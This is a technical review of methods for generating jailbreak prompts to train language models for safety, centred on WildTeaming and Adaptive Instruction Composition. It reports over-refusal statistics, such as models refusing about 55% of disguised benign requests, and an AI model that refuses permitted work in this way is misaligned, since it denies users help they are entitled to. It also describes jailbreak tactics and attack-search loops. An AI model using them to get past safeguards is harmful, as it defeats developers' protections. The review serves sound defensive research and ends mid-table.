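# Generating Jailbreak Prompts for Safety Training: Random Combination and Search Guided by Results

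## From attack prompts to safety training data

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks start from a direct request, a plainly worded harmful request that the model refuses, and wrap it in a tactic such as a fictional frame or a role for the model to play. Red-teaming is the wider practice of searching for prompts that elicit harmful answers, usually so that the developer can fix the weakness before release. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) treats jailbreaking as the harder branch of red-teaming, because the attacker has to rework requests that the model already refuses.

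Developers also train the model on the attacks, pairing each one with a safe answer. This takes more attacks than people can write by hand at a reasonable cost, so researchers have other language models write them. The methods differ in whether they use the results of earlier attacks. Random composition ignores those results and combines requests and tactics drawn at random from a stock. Outcome-informed search uses them to choose or write later attacks.

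### The loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage loop that both approaches use. An attacker model writes a prompt. The model under test, called the target, answers it. A judge, either a classifier or another language model, classifies the answer as harmful or not. Safety fine-tuning adds a fourth stage, in which the developer pairs the prompt with a safe answer and trains the target on the pair.

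As a harmless example, suppose the target model has learned not to reveal the number 7, and the attack tactic is fictional framing. The attacker model writes a prompt asking for a story in which a character reads the number aloud. If the target's story contains a 7, the judge marks the attack as successful, and the prompt goes into the training set with an answer that doesn't reveal the number.

The safe answer can take several forms. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, attach the same stock refusal to every attack. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses only the attacks that worked and trains the target to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer it gave. Tava also includes harmless requests, for which the target is trained to prefer answering over refusing. Without a safeguard like this, a target can learn to over-refuse,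 turning down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The *WildTeaming at Scale* dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers includes such harmless requests for the same reason. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, score each of the target's answers −1 if it is harmful, 0 if it is a bare refusal and +1 if it is both safe and helpful.

### Counting successes

The standard measure of an attack method is its attack success rate, which testers calculate either per prompt or per behaviour. The per-prompt rate is the fraction of attempted prompts that succeed. The per-behaviour rate is the fraction of harmful behaviours on a fixed list that the attack elicits at least once in several tries.

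The gap between the two can be enormous. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work this out for *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392 and get 98%. The 392 comes from a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat (2023), in which one method got 392 answers per request and its rival got one. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 direct requests to Llama 2 7B Chat (2023), 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success, with no jailbreak involved. (Some of those requests were barely harmful to begin with, as they point out.)

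*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of rate. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (2023), 56.7% of 10,000 attempts succeeded. Against the same model on HarmBench, a public list of harmful behaviours, the success rate was 100%, but the system had up to 150 attempts at each behaviour and a different judge marked the answers. The two figures are compatible, and neither measures variety, since one tactic could in principle have succeeded on every behaviour on the list.

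Judges make mistakes, too. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets each give a harmful answer half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each target's answers correctly. The reported success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one target and mostly misses on the other. Such errors affect outcome-informed search as well as reported rates, since the search learns from the judge's wrong verdicts along with its correct ones. Kwon and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier gave gibberish scores of around 0.2 to 0.3 out of 1. Attacker models trained on the raw score drifted into gibberish and ended up with no successful attacks.

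### Measuring variety

Developers would like to know the coverage of a set of successful attacks, meaning how many different kinds of weakness it reveals. Nobody can count the kinds of weakness directly, so researchers instead measure how much the prompts differ.

Some measures use embeddings. An embedding model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and places prompts with similar meanings close together. Cosine similarity compares two vectors, with a value of 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. *OpenRT* (2026) averages the distance between all pairs of successful prompts.

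Other researchers group prompts whose similarity passes some threshold and count the groups, which they call unique attacks or unique clusters. Kwon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7. *WildTeaming at Scale* sets it at 0.75 and adds a stricter test, which measures how often a method finds one, two, three, four or five different attacks on the same request within 30 tries. The score is the average of those five rates, so a method that always found one attack and never a second would score 20%. AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, succeeded on 89.3% of behaviours on Vicuna-7B (2023) but scored 19.4% on the stricter test.

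Self-BLEU measures only wording overlap. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and self-BLEU compares each prompt with the others in its set, so a high score means repetition. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports 1 minus self-BLEU as its diversity score.

All of these measures are rough. Tava found that, even before any training, the longest pairs of prompts sat closer together than the shortest ones (average distances of about 0.20 against 0.25), so an attacker model can look less varied just because it writes longer prompts. Small surface edits can inflate the distances. *AutoPI* (2026), which studies the related problem of malicious instructions planted in material that AI agents read, therefore swaps names and goals for placeholders before comparing attacks. It also compares methods at equal numbers of attacks, because coverage grows with the count. In *Diverse and Effective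 Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report that one version of their attacker model did well on the usual diversity metrics, but when they looked at its attacks, they found that it often relied on a fairly small set of tactics.

### What to keep from a success

Suppose the story prompt about the number 7 works. Random composition can add it to the training set, but it draws the next request and tactic just as it would have if the prompt had failed. Outcome-informed search requires a choice about what to carry forward from the success, and there are more options than one might expect.

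After a successful attack, a method can keep the prompt itself, as an example for the attacker model to imitate or a draft for it to alter. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, store high-scoring prompts and later retrain the attacker model on them. A method can also break the attack into its ingredients and record only, for example, that fictional framing worked with this kind of request. Zymet and colleagues do roughly that. They score each outcome and train a small network on the scores to predict how well untried combinations will work, since their ingredients allow more than eight trillion combinations. A method can also store a strategy, which is a description of what made the attack work that the attacker model can apply to an unrelated request. Finally, a method can use reinforcement learning, which stores nothing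 readable and instead updates the attacker model's weights so that prompts like the successful one become more likely.

Each choice has a drawback. An exact prompt preserves whatever made it work, including details that nobody has identified, but reusing it mostly produces near-copies. A strategy should apply more widely, but it may leave out the detail that mattered. Updated weights can generalise, but the standard training objective rewards the prompts' average success, so once one prompt works reliably, finding a second kind doesn't raise the average. Lee and colleagues note that the attacker model can end up producing a single prompt, the extreme case of mode collapse.

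### A hundred kinds of attack

Success and coverage can diverge widely, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there are 100 kinds of attack on a target, of which ten succeed half the time, thirty succeed 5% of the time, and sixty never succeed. Three attackers each get 1,000 attempts.

One attacker picks a kind at random every time. Its chance of success per attempt is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.065, so it can expect 65 successes in 1,000 attempts. By then it has broken a given easy kind with probability 1 − 0.995^1000, about 99%, and a given hard kind with probability 1 − 0.9995^1000, about 39%. It can therefore expect to break about 10 easy kinds and 12 hard ones.

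Another attacker finds an easy kind by chance and keeps using it. The last one cycles through the kinds and drops each after its first success.

| Attacker | Expected successes | Success rate per prompt | Kinds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples at random | 65 | 6.5% | about 22 |
| Locks on to one easy kind | 500 | 50% | 1 |
| Leaves each kind after one success | about 24 | about 2.4% | about 24 |

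Ranking the attackers by success rate gives the reverse of ranking them by coverage. The 500 successes all exploit the same weakness, so training on them leaves the model open to the other 39 kinds of attack that work.

The attacker that moves on barely beats random sampling because it spends about 700 of its 1,000 attempts on the sixty kinds that never work. The example assumes that the attacker can't learn anything about one kind from results for another. Real attacks resemble one another, and search gains more when a result carries over. If the attacker could rule out all sixty kinds that never work at the start, it would need only about 620 attempts on average to find all forty working ones (two for each easy kind and twenty for each hard one). Real methods fall somewhere between these two cases. *Active Attacks* (2025) makes the attacker move on in a different way, by applying safety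 fine-tuning to the target during the search. This pushes the attacker model toward regions it has not yet explored.

### Sampling against reinforcement learning

Perez and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind on real models. They used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher (2021) both as the attacker model and as the basis for the target chatbot, and they looked for offensive replies. Plain sampling produced half a million questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning, with the weakest penalty for straying from the starting model, raised that rate to 42.3%. It also raised self-BLEU from 42.3 to 84.4, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker model had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, which tended to draw offensive replies. With the strongest penalty they tried, the success rate was 13.9% and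 self-BLEU was only 51.8.

Kwon and colleagues found an even starker split between success and variety when Qwen2.5-1.5B attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, both small models from 2024. An attacker trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded with 91.7% of 1,024 prompts, but those roughly 940 successes fell into only 3 clusters. An attacker that only saw examples in its prompt succeeded with 2.5%, about 26 prompts, spread over 21 clusters. Their own method, which trains the attacker to produce attacks in proportion to their reward, combined high success with variety, reaching 92.6% with 134 clusters.

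The narrowing is milder in Tava's experiment, which trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker (2024) against Phi-4-mini (2025). After 24 updates, the attacks on a given behaviour retained 61% to 63% of their original spread. The share of behaviours for which the first attempt succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Some of the lost spread reflects longer prompts; among prompts of similar length, 68% to 72% of the spread remained.

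Perez and colleagues found that feedback can raise an attacker's success rate with little loss of variety in wording. They gave a smaller, 7-billion-parameter attacker model a few earlier questions as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies, which is a very light form of outcome-informed search. Compared with plain sampling, the strongest version raised the rate of offensive replies from 4.3% to 13.4%, while self-BLEU rose only from 32.5 to 33.7. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive also rose, from 4.8% to 36.1%. More of the questions came to rely on being offensive first, a kind of convergence that self-BLEU doesn't measure.

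## WildTeaming: combining known tactics at random

WildTeaming is the clearest example of random composition, and developers still train models on the dataset it produced. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes how the researchers first collected tactics that ordinary users had tried on chatbots. They then had a language model rewrite harmful requests, using a few randomly chosen tactics each time. The selection doesn't depend on earlier results, except that every tactic in the collection comes from a prompt that had already worked on a model.

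### Mining tactics from chat logs

The researchers started with two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They took the single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the prompt or the answer. To remove undisguised requests, they gave the prompts to Tulu2-7B (2023), a model with light safety training. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged Tulu2's answer harmful, which left about 16,850 prompts.

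The researchers then read roughly 200 of the remaining prompts and listed 35 tactics by hand, each with a definition. For each prompt, GPT-4 extracted the underlying direct request, identified the tactics on the list, and named and defined any new ones, quoting the passage where each tactic appeared. This produced 105,438 tactics, many of which were the same idea under different names. Grouping the definitions by embedding similarity left 5,688 clusters, including fictional framing, coded language, false professional pretexts and claims that everyone involved has consented.

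The paper compares that number with much smaller ones, such as the 162 clusters in 400 attacks by PAIR, a method in which an attacker model revises its prompt after each failure. Much of the gap exists because the chat logs contain more prompts. A collection of only 666 "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which are jailbreak templates that users passed around online, already contains 510 clusters. The number of tactics per prompt is a fairer comparison. Jailbreaks that people wrote for their own purposes averaged 6.26 tactics in the chat logs and 6.57 in the DAN collection, compared with 4.64 for PAIR and only about 2 in three public safety-training datasets of the time.

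The Tulu2 filter selects for success, but only loosely, because it tests whole prompts. Every tactic in a successful prompt joins the stock, whether or not it helped. If a user politely asks for a story in which the number 7 appears in a table, and the model reveals the number, then politeness (which is on the list of 35), fictional framing and the table all count as tactics, even though the story alone may have been enough. The filter can also discard tactics that would work on other models. A small model from 2023 may fail to decode a coded request that a stronger model would understand and answer, which keeps the prompt out of the stock. Successful prompts were presumably overrepresented in the logs even before filtering, since users repeat and share the prompts that work for them.

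### Rewriting and pruning

For each attack, the method draws a few tactics and gives them to the attacker model, Mixtral-8×7B (2023), together with a direct request. The attacker is instructed to use as many of the tactics as possible while still asking for exactly the same information. It may skip tactics that clash and add others of its own, so the finished attack doesn't always use exactly the tactics drawn. Its input includes nothing about earlier attacks. Choosing three tactics from 5,688 clusters already allows about 31 billion combinations for a single request, which is too many to try them all.

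Rewriting a harmful request often changes what it asks for or makes it harmless. For example, if told to disguise "reveal the number 7" as a play, the attacker model might write a scene in which a character reads out a date instead, or a harmless scene about why people keep numbers secret. Two classifiers are meant to remove such prompts before they reach the target model.

The off-topic pruner is a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It drops attacks that appear to contradict the original request. The low-risk pruner is a Llama 2 7B model (2023) that the researchers fine-tuned to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. On 3,091 human-labeled prompts, it classified 90% of the direct prompts correctly but only 81% of the disguised ones, the kind it sorts here. Neither pruner uses the target model's answers,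 and when either rejects an attack, the method starts again with a new one.

### Random draws against search

The researchers compared WildTeaming with PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG on 159 behaviours from HarmBench. The other three methods use feedback while they work on a request. GCG, for example, uses the target model's gradients to tune a string of characters that it appends to the request. WildTeaming gets no feedback between tries, although two judges choose which of its attacks goes to the final test, as they do for PAIR.

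The table shows the share of behaviours for which each method found a working attack, followed by the method's variety score, a stricter measure of how well it finds up to five different attacks in 30 tries.

| Target | WildTeaming, success per behaviour | PAIR, success per behaviour | WildTeaming, variety score | PAIR, variety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (2023) | 93.1% | 94.3% | 88.1% | 59.5% |
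| Tulu2-DPO-7B (2023) | 96.9% | 95.0% | 87.8% | 62.1% |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 95.0% | 95.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixtral-8×7B (2023) | 98.1% | 97.5% | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 92.5% | 88.7% | 65.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 79.9% | 78.6% | 60.1% | 44.9% |

The two methods break about the same share of behaviours, with a difference on Vicuna of two out of 159. WildTeaming's attacks are much more varied, except on GPT-3.5. AutoDAN broke 89% to 94% of behaviours on the four open models, but its variety score was only about 20% on each. GCG broke between 52% and 90% of behaviours on the three 7B models. The researchers didn't measure its variety because generating 30 candidates for one request would have taken about 15 hours on a single GPU.

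PAIR and WildTeaming differ in more than their use of feedback and randomness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. PAIR is designed to stop when it finds a working attack, not to find five, and it lacks a stock of mined tactics. Its extra repetition is mostly within individual requests. On Vicuna, the first five successful attacks on a behaviour had an average similarity of 0.790 for PAIR and 0.722 for WildTeaming, but the figures for all successful attacks together were nearly the same (0.530 and 0.527).

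Smaller tests on 41 other behaviours, again with Vicuna-7B as the target, varied the number of random tactics in each attack. With one tactic, the variety score was 65.4%, not far above PAIR's 56.1%. With four it reached 80.5%, and a fifth and sixth added nothing. So mixing several tactics accounts for more of WildTeaming's lead than having a large stock to pick from.

The main comparison wasn't fully random either, because every attack combined three random tactics with a fixed one, which supplies an opening sentence for the target's answer. The researchers fixed this tactic because PAIR also relies on it. Replacing it with a fourth random tactic lowered the variety score from 86.8% to 80.5%, still far above PAIR's. Success per behaviour fell from 95.1% to 92.7%, a difference of one behaviour out of 41.

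Pruning did not change the share of behaviours broken, which was 95.1% with both pruners, either one alone, or neither. It reduced the average number of tries needed for a success from 3.64 to 2.46, mostly because of the low-risk pruner, and raised the variety score from 83.4% to 86.8%. Needing fewer tries is useful when the target is expensive to run, though the method requires extra calls to the attacker model and the classifiers.

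If random draws mainly waste attempts, a better-informed choice of tactics should raise the success rate but reveal broadly the same weaknesses in a model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports roughly that pattern. Combinations chosen by experts succeeded more often than random ones from the same set of tactics, but both approaches found the same weak subject areas in the Grok and Gemini models tested. Zymet and colleagues tested the idea more directly by replacing the random draw with a learned one.

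### The WildJailbreak dataset

The researchers' larger aim was training data. WildJailbreak, the dataset of 262,000 items mentioned earlier, has four parts.

| Part | Items | Answer paired with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 50,050 | A refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives |
| Direct benign requests | 50,050 | A helpful answer |
| Disguised harmful requests | 82,728 | The refusal from the direct version |
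| Disguised benign requests | 78,706 | A helpful answer |

GPT-4 wrote the direct requests, both harmful and benign. The harmful ones cover 13 categories of risk. Many of the benign ones, such as a question about hacking through a jungle, use the vocabulary of harmful requests. WildTeaming then disguised both sets, using GPT-4 and Mixtral-8×7B as attacker models. Each disguised harmful request keeps the refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for its direct version, so the model learns to respond to both in the same way.

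The disguised benign requests are unusual because they have the role play, invented scenarios and coded language of a jailbreak but ask a harmless question. If the harmful prompt asks for a play in which a character reads out the number 7, a benign look-alike might ask for the same play with the number 8, which the target is allowed to reveal. A model trained on both can't rely on the play alone to tell which request to refuse.

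For the training attacks, the researchers drew two to seven tactics at a time from the 500 most frequent clusters. Using only these clusters adds a little more information about success, since they appeared in many prompts that got past the Tulu2 filter. It also leaves out more than 5,000 rarer clusters and much of the variety that the mining had found. After combining the tactics, the researchers didn't run the attacks against the model they were about to train or keep only the ones that worked.

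The test set contains 2,000 disguised harmful requests based on HarmBench behaviours, which don't overlap with the requests in the training data. From about 12,000 candidates, the researchers kept attacks that broke at least one of several weak models, so the test set is harder than an unfiltered sample. They didn't filter the training attacks this way, and a strong target may already refuse many of them.

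*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) suggests how few of WildJailbreak's prompts may be informative for a particular model. The Qwen researchers gave Qwen3-4B (2025) each of the dataset's harmful training prompts, direct and disguised, eight times. They kept only prompts that drew a mixture of safe and unsafe answers, because reinforcement learning has nothing to compare when all eight answers get the same verdict. That left 6,700 samples when the model answered straight away and 13,700 when it reasoned first, or about 5% and 10% of the roughly 133,000 prompts. The discarded prompts include some that drew unsafe answers every time, so these percentages aren't failure rates. Filtering this way combines the two approaches with little compute: it starts with randomly composed attacks and uses the target's answers to choose which ones to train on.

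### What the training achieved

In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B (2023) on about 300,000 general examples and 200,000 items from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from each of its four parts. A model trained on Tulu2Mix, the original general mix, gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the test attacks. With WildJailbreak, the rate was 1.7%.

The drop is even larger against the proper baseline, a model trained on Tulu2Mix without its refusals, which had an attack success rate of 71.0%. The researchers had removed the refusals before adding WildJailbreak because some of these responses refused at first and then complied. The safety data hardly hurt general ability. Compared with that baseline, the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29, while the win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, fell from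 75.9% to 74.6%.

The researchers then trained models with some of the parts left out. The next table shows how often attacks from WildJailbreak's own test set and attacks built on DAN templates succeeded against each model, how often the model answered direct harmful requests from HarmBench, and how often it refused disguised benign requests. Lower is better in every column.

| WildJailbreak data used | Own test attacks | DAN templates | Direct harmful requests | Benign requests refused |
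|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Direct only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| Disguised harmful only | 1.0% | 44.3% | 32.1% | 54.8% |

Training on direct requests did little to help the model resist disguised ones, and the model trained only on disguised prompts still answered about a fifth of the plain harmful requests. A model evidently needs examples of both, even though one might expect a model that can see through a fictional frame to refuse the same sort of request stated openly.

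Training only on the harmful data gave the best results on the dataset's own attacks, but the resulting model refused about 55% of harmless requests in disguise. It was only slightly more cautious with undisguised requests. On XSTest, a standard test of benign questions that sound dangerous, it refused 10.0%, against 8.8% for the model trained on all four parts. Every disguised prompt in its training data was harmful, and the model seems to have learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm.

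The DAN column is more surprising. The harmful-only model gave in to 36.7% of these famous jailbreak templates, even though a model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak should resist them well. The disguised-only model, which also trained on two of the four parts, gave in to 16.0%. A plausible explanation is that the harmful-only model learned the look of WildTeaming's prompts, which DAN templates don't share, while the benign look-alikes forced the other model to pay attention to the request inside. If so, benign data helps resistance carry over to unfamiliar attacks, as well as preventing over-refusal. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in the 300 test prompts, but the paper gives only one figure per mixture, so we can't tell how much the result would vary between training runs.

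### How much data it takes

In another series of experiments, the researchers halved the general data and varied the amount of WildJailbreak. Adding 2,000 items, about 500 from each part, cut attack success on the dataset's own test from 72.5% to 9.5%, and 60,000 items cut it to 2.3%. Resistance to DAN templates required more data, with attack success falling from 74.7% to 33.7% with 2,000 items and 14.3% with 60,000. Refusals of disguised benign requests rose from 0.4% to 8.8% with 2,000 items, then fell to 3.2% with 60,000.

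Training on more direct requests was no substitute for training on attacks. When a model was trained on 2,000 direct requests and no disguised ones, 64.0% of the test attacks succeeded. Using thirty times as many direct requests lowered that only to 57.0%.

Surprisingly, about 500 disguised harmful prompts, along with their benign counterparts, can remove most of the problem, though this is probably due as much to the test as to the training. The test attacks use the same 500 clusters and went through the same pruners as the training attacks, so the two sets share a recognisable style. The words "you are a" appear 15,371 times in the 82,728 training attacks, even though the researchers had thinned out the most common openings. The 1.7% figure therefore measures resistance to new examples of a familiar kind of attack. The 14.0% on DAN templates is a better guide to how the model handles attacks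 from elsewhere, but even that may overstate its resistance, since the chat logs contain DAN-type prompts.

Even so, the model trained on WildJailbreak resisted DAN templates better than one trained on public safety data that included DAN prompts, which gave in to 27.3% of them. The researchers suspect that poor answers in the public data were partly responsible. Two of the public datasets consist of pairs of answers marked with which one people preferred, and the preferred answer isn't necessarily a good one to imitate. So the comparison reflects the quality of the refusals as well as the attacks.

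### Later models and the WildJailbreak test

Ai2, the research institute that leads the project, released 7B and 13B models trained on the dataset. WildJailbreak is also part of the safety data for Tülu 3, Ai2's 2024 recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. OLMo 2 1B (2025) follows that recipe. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes WildJailbreak as a popular training set and reports test scores between 50.7% and 86.7% for its 8B models and competing models of similar size, where higher is safer.

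Other papers have used parts of the dataset. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses the disguised benign requests to test for over-refusal. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) combines WildJailbreak prompts with attacks from PAIR and two other methods, and finds that adding these attacks improves resistance to methods absent from training. This is a hint that randomly combining tactics from one collection leaves gaps, however many combinations are possible.

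The test set was still difficult for some models in 2025. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists scores from 12.6% to 99.6% on the harmful prompts. The model with 99.6% scored only 5.7% on the benign prompts, so it apparently refused nearly everything.

Training Qwen3-4B for safety alone led to the same problem of excessive refusal, which a different reward reduced. Before the extra safety training, one judge rated 64.7% of the model's answers safe and another rated 47.5% safe. When the Qwen researchers rewarded only safety, both figures rose to nearly 100%, but the model refused 96.6% of requests. They then changed the reward to penalize unsafe answers most, penalize refusals less, and reward all other answers for helpfulness. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, lower than before the extra training, while the first judge rated 98.1% of answers safe and the second 86.5%. In ordinary fine-tuning, benign prompts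 that resemble harmful ones discourage blanket refusal. This training used only WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, so the reward served that purpose instead.

Figures from 2026 are further apart still. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, ran the 2,000 test attacks against four recent models. The attack success rate was 85.15% for Ministral-3-14B, 35.15% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 11.05% for Qwen3.6-27B and 2.10% for Safin-1. After training on attacks derived from WildJailbreak's training prompts, some of them produced by outcome-informed methods, all four were at 2.60% or lower. (These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because the judge was different and counted only the most serious violations.)

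However, a low score on this test is only weak evidence that a model will resist other attacks. The test attacks succeeded 2.10% of the time against Safin-1 before any extra training, while X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 64.78% of behaviours. The gap is partly because X-Teaming gets many tries at each behaviour, while each test prompt gets one. But the test is also a set of single prompts from 2024, which can't adapt to the model's replies.

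A more basic doubt about any fixed collection of attacks is whether different models have the same weak points. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 small models of 1 billion parameters each. All received Tülu 3's safety training, which includes WildJailbreak. The researchers tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and compared which prompts got past which models. Two copies of the same base model, given the safety data in different orders, had almost identical weak points, with a correlation of 0.984. When the base models came from separate training runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of such pairs.

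This is a reason to search against the model one wants to protect, since even a model with the same data and the same safety training can have a different worst weakness. But models also share many weaknesses. Chang and colleagues also took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on models from other training runs on the same data. The prompts succeeded only about 7% less often on those models, so attacks written without a particular target can still be useful against most of them.

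## Adaptive Instruction Composition: learning which combinations work

Zymet and colleagues, a team at the bank Capital One, set out to change only one major part of WildTeaming, the random draw. Their system, Adaptive Instruction Composition, uses the same requests, tactics and attacker prompt, but a small neural network predicts which combinations will get past a particular target and learns from every attempt. Because so little else differs, their experiments come closer than most to isolating what feedback adds. They published the work in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

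### Turning combinations into numbers

The stock contains 50,500 direct requests and 13,311 tactics. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 672 million combinations, and adding a second tactic raises that to about 8.9 trillion, or half as many if the order of the tactics doesn't matter. Most of the experiments used one tactic per attack, but even then a run of 10,000 attempts tries only about one combination in 67,000. A result is therefore of little use unless it helps predict how untried combinations will perform.

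Embeddings let the network apply what it learns from one combination to similar ones. An embedding model turns each request and each tactic into 768 numbers, and a second program, UMAP, compresses these to 10 in a way that tends to keep similar texts close together. The network takes the request's 10 numbers and the tactic's 10 as input, and has one hidden layer of 100 units and 2,201 weights in total. If a request to reveal the number 7 succeeds when framed as a bedtime story, the predicted chance of success also rises for the same request framed as a puppet show, because the two framings have similar embeddings.

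For each attempt, the system draws 500 combinations at random, scores them and passes the highest-scoring one to the attacker model, Mixtral-8×7B (2023), which writes the attack. If WildTeaming's off-topic pruner rejects the result, the system starts again. Otherwise the target answers, and the judge, Llama Guard 2 (2024), labels the answer 1 for harmful or 0 for safe. The system then adjusts the network's weights by one small step to fit all the judge's labels so far. If the attack worked, the system also blocks that exact combination for the rest of the run.

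Zymet and colleagues say that the blocking forces the network to generalise, but it probably makes little difference. A run draws 5 million candidates at random from 672 million combinations, so even with 4,500 successes spread over the run, blocked combinations would come up again only about 17 times in total. The random draw already makes exact repetition rare, but it doesn't prevent looser repetition. Each request comes up about 99 times in a run, nearly always with a different tactic, and the system can pick it every time.

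### Thompson sampling

The system should sometimes try combinations other than the one with the best predicted success rate, especially early on, when the predictions rest on a handful of results. Otherwise it might settle on the first combination that worked. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who has to divide a limited number of pulls between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better.

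Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a simple and effective solution. It keeps a probability distribution for each option's reward, draws one random value from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. An option that has been tried only a few times has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be picked. If its rewards turn out to be low, its distribution narrows around a low value and the method rarely picks it again.

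Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, worked out how to do this when a neural network predicts the reward. In the version that Zymet and colleagues used, the score of a combination *x* comes from a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

μ = *f*(*x*)

σ² = λ · *g*(*x*)ᵀ *U*⁻¹ *g*(*x*)

The mean is the network's output. The variance depends on the gradient *g*(*x*), which lists how much a small change in each of the 2,201 weights would change the output. The matrix *U* records which weights earlier attempts have tested. It starts as λ times the identity matrix, and after each attempt the system adds *g*(*x*)*g*(*x*)ᵀ for the combination it chose. A combination that relies on the same weights as many earlier ones therefore gets a small variance, and one that relies on untested weights gets a large one. To save time, the code keeps only the diagonal entries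 *u*ᵢ of *U*, so the variance is the sum of λ*g*ᵢ²/*u*ᵢ over all the weights.

The setting λ controls how fast the uncertainty shrinks. For a network with a single weight whose gradient is always 1, the variance after *n* attempts is λ/(λ + *n*). It starts at 1 for any λ. After 100 attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.10 with λ = 1 but only 0.01 with λ = 0.01.

A tenfold difference in spread greatly changes which candidate is chosen. Suppose candidate A has a mean of 0.30 and a spread of 0.02, while candidate B has a mean of 0.20 and a spread of 0.15. The difference between their draws, B minus A, has a mean of −0.10 and a spread of √(0.02² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.151, so B's draw is higher about 25% of the time. If both spreads shrink tenfold, B's draw is higher about once in 50 billion times.

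The effect is stronger with 500 candidates. If one candidate resembles A and the other 499 resemble B, the highest B draw averages about 0.66, and A almost never wins. With the smaller spreads, the highest B draw averages about 0.25, and A nearly always wins.

Zymet and colleagues ran the system at two settings. The cautious one, which they call "subtle", uses λ = 1 and explores for longer. The aggressive one uses λ = 0.1 or 0.01 and settles on combinations early.

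Zhang and colleagues proved that their original algorithm's total shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option available, grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero. But for 10,000 attempts, the proof requires a network with more than 10^60 hidden units, before constants. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between theory and practice, and got good results with 100 units, the same number used here. Evidence that the method works for red-teaming therefore has to come from experiments. The proof also covers only reward, which here is the judge's verdict, with no bonus for variety. Any variety comes from the random candidates and any remaining uncertainty.

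### Ten thousand attempts

Zymet and colleagues compared random composition with both settings on three targets: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (2023), Llama-3-70B-Instruct (2024) and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (2024). Each run had 10,000 attempts, with one tactic per attempt. The table gives the number of successful attacks, how many different requests and tactics they used, and the average cosine similarity between them, where lower means more varied.

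| Target | Method | Successes | Requests | Tactics | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Random | 2,521 | 2,408 | 2,293 | 0.271 |
| Mistral-7B | Cautious | 3,626 | 3,021 | 2,904 | 0.270 |
| Mistral-7B | Aggressive | 5,673 | 2,613 | 4,068 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3-70B | Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
| Llama-3-70B | Cautious | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Llama-3-70B | Aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |
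| Llama-3.3-70B | Random | 1,830 | 1,763 | 1,696 | 0.266 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Cautious | 2,465 | 2,240 | 2,136 | 0.269 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Aggressive | 5,579 | 1,900 | 3,435 | 0.353 |

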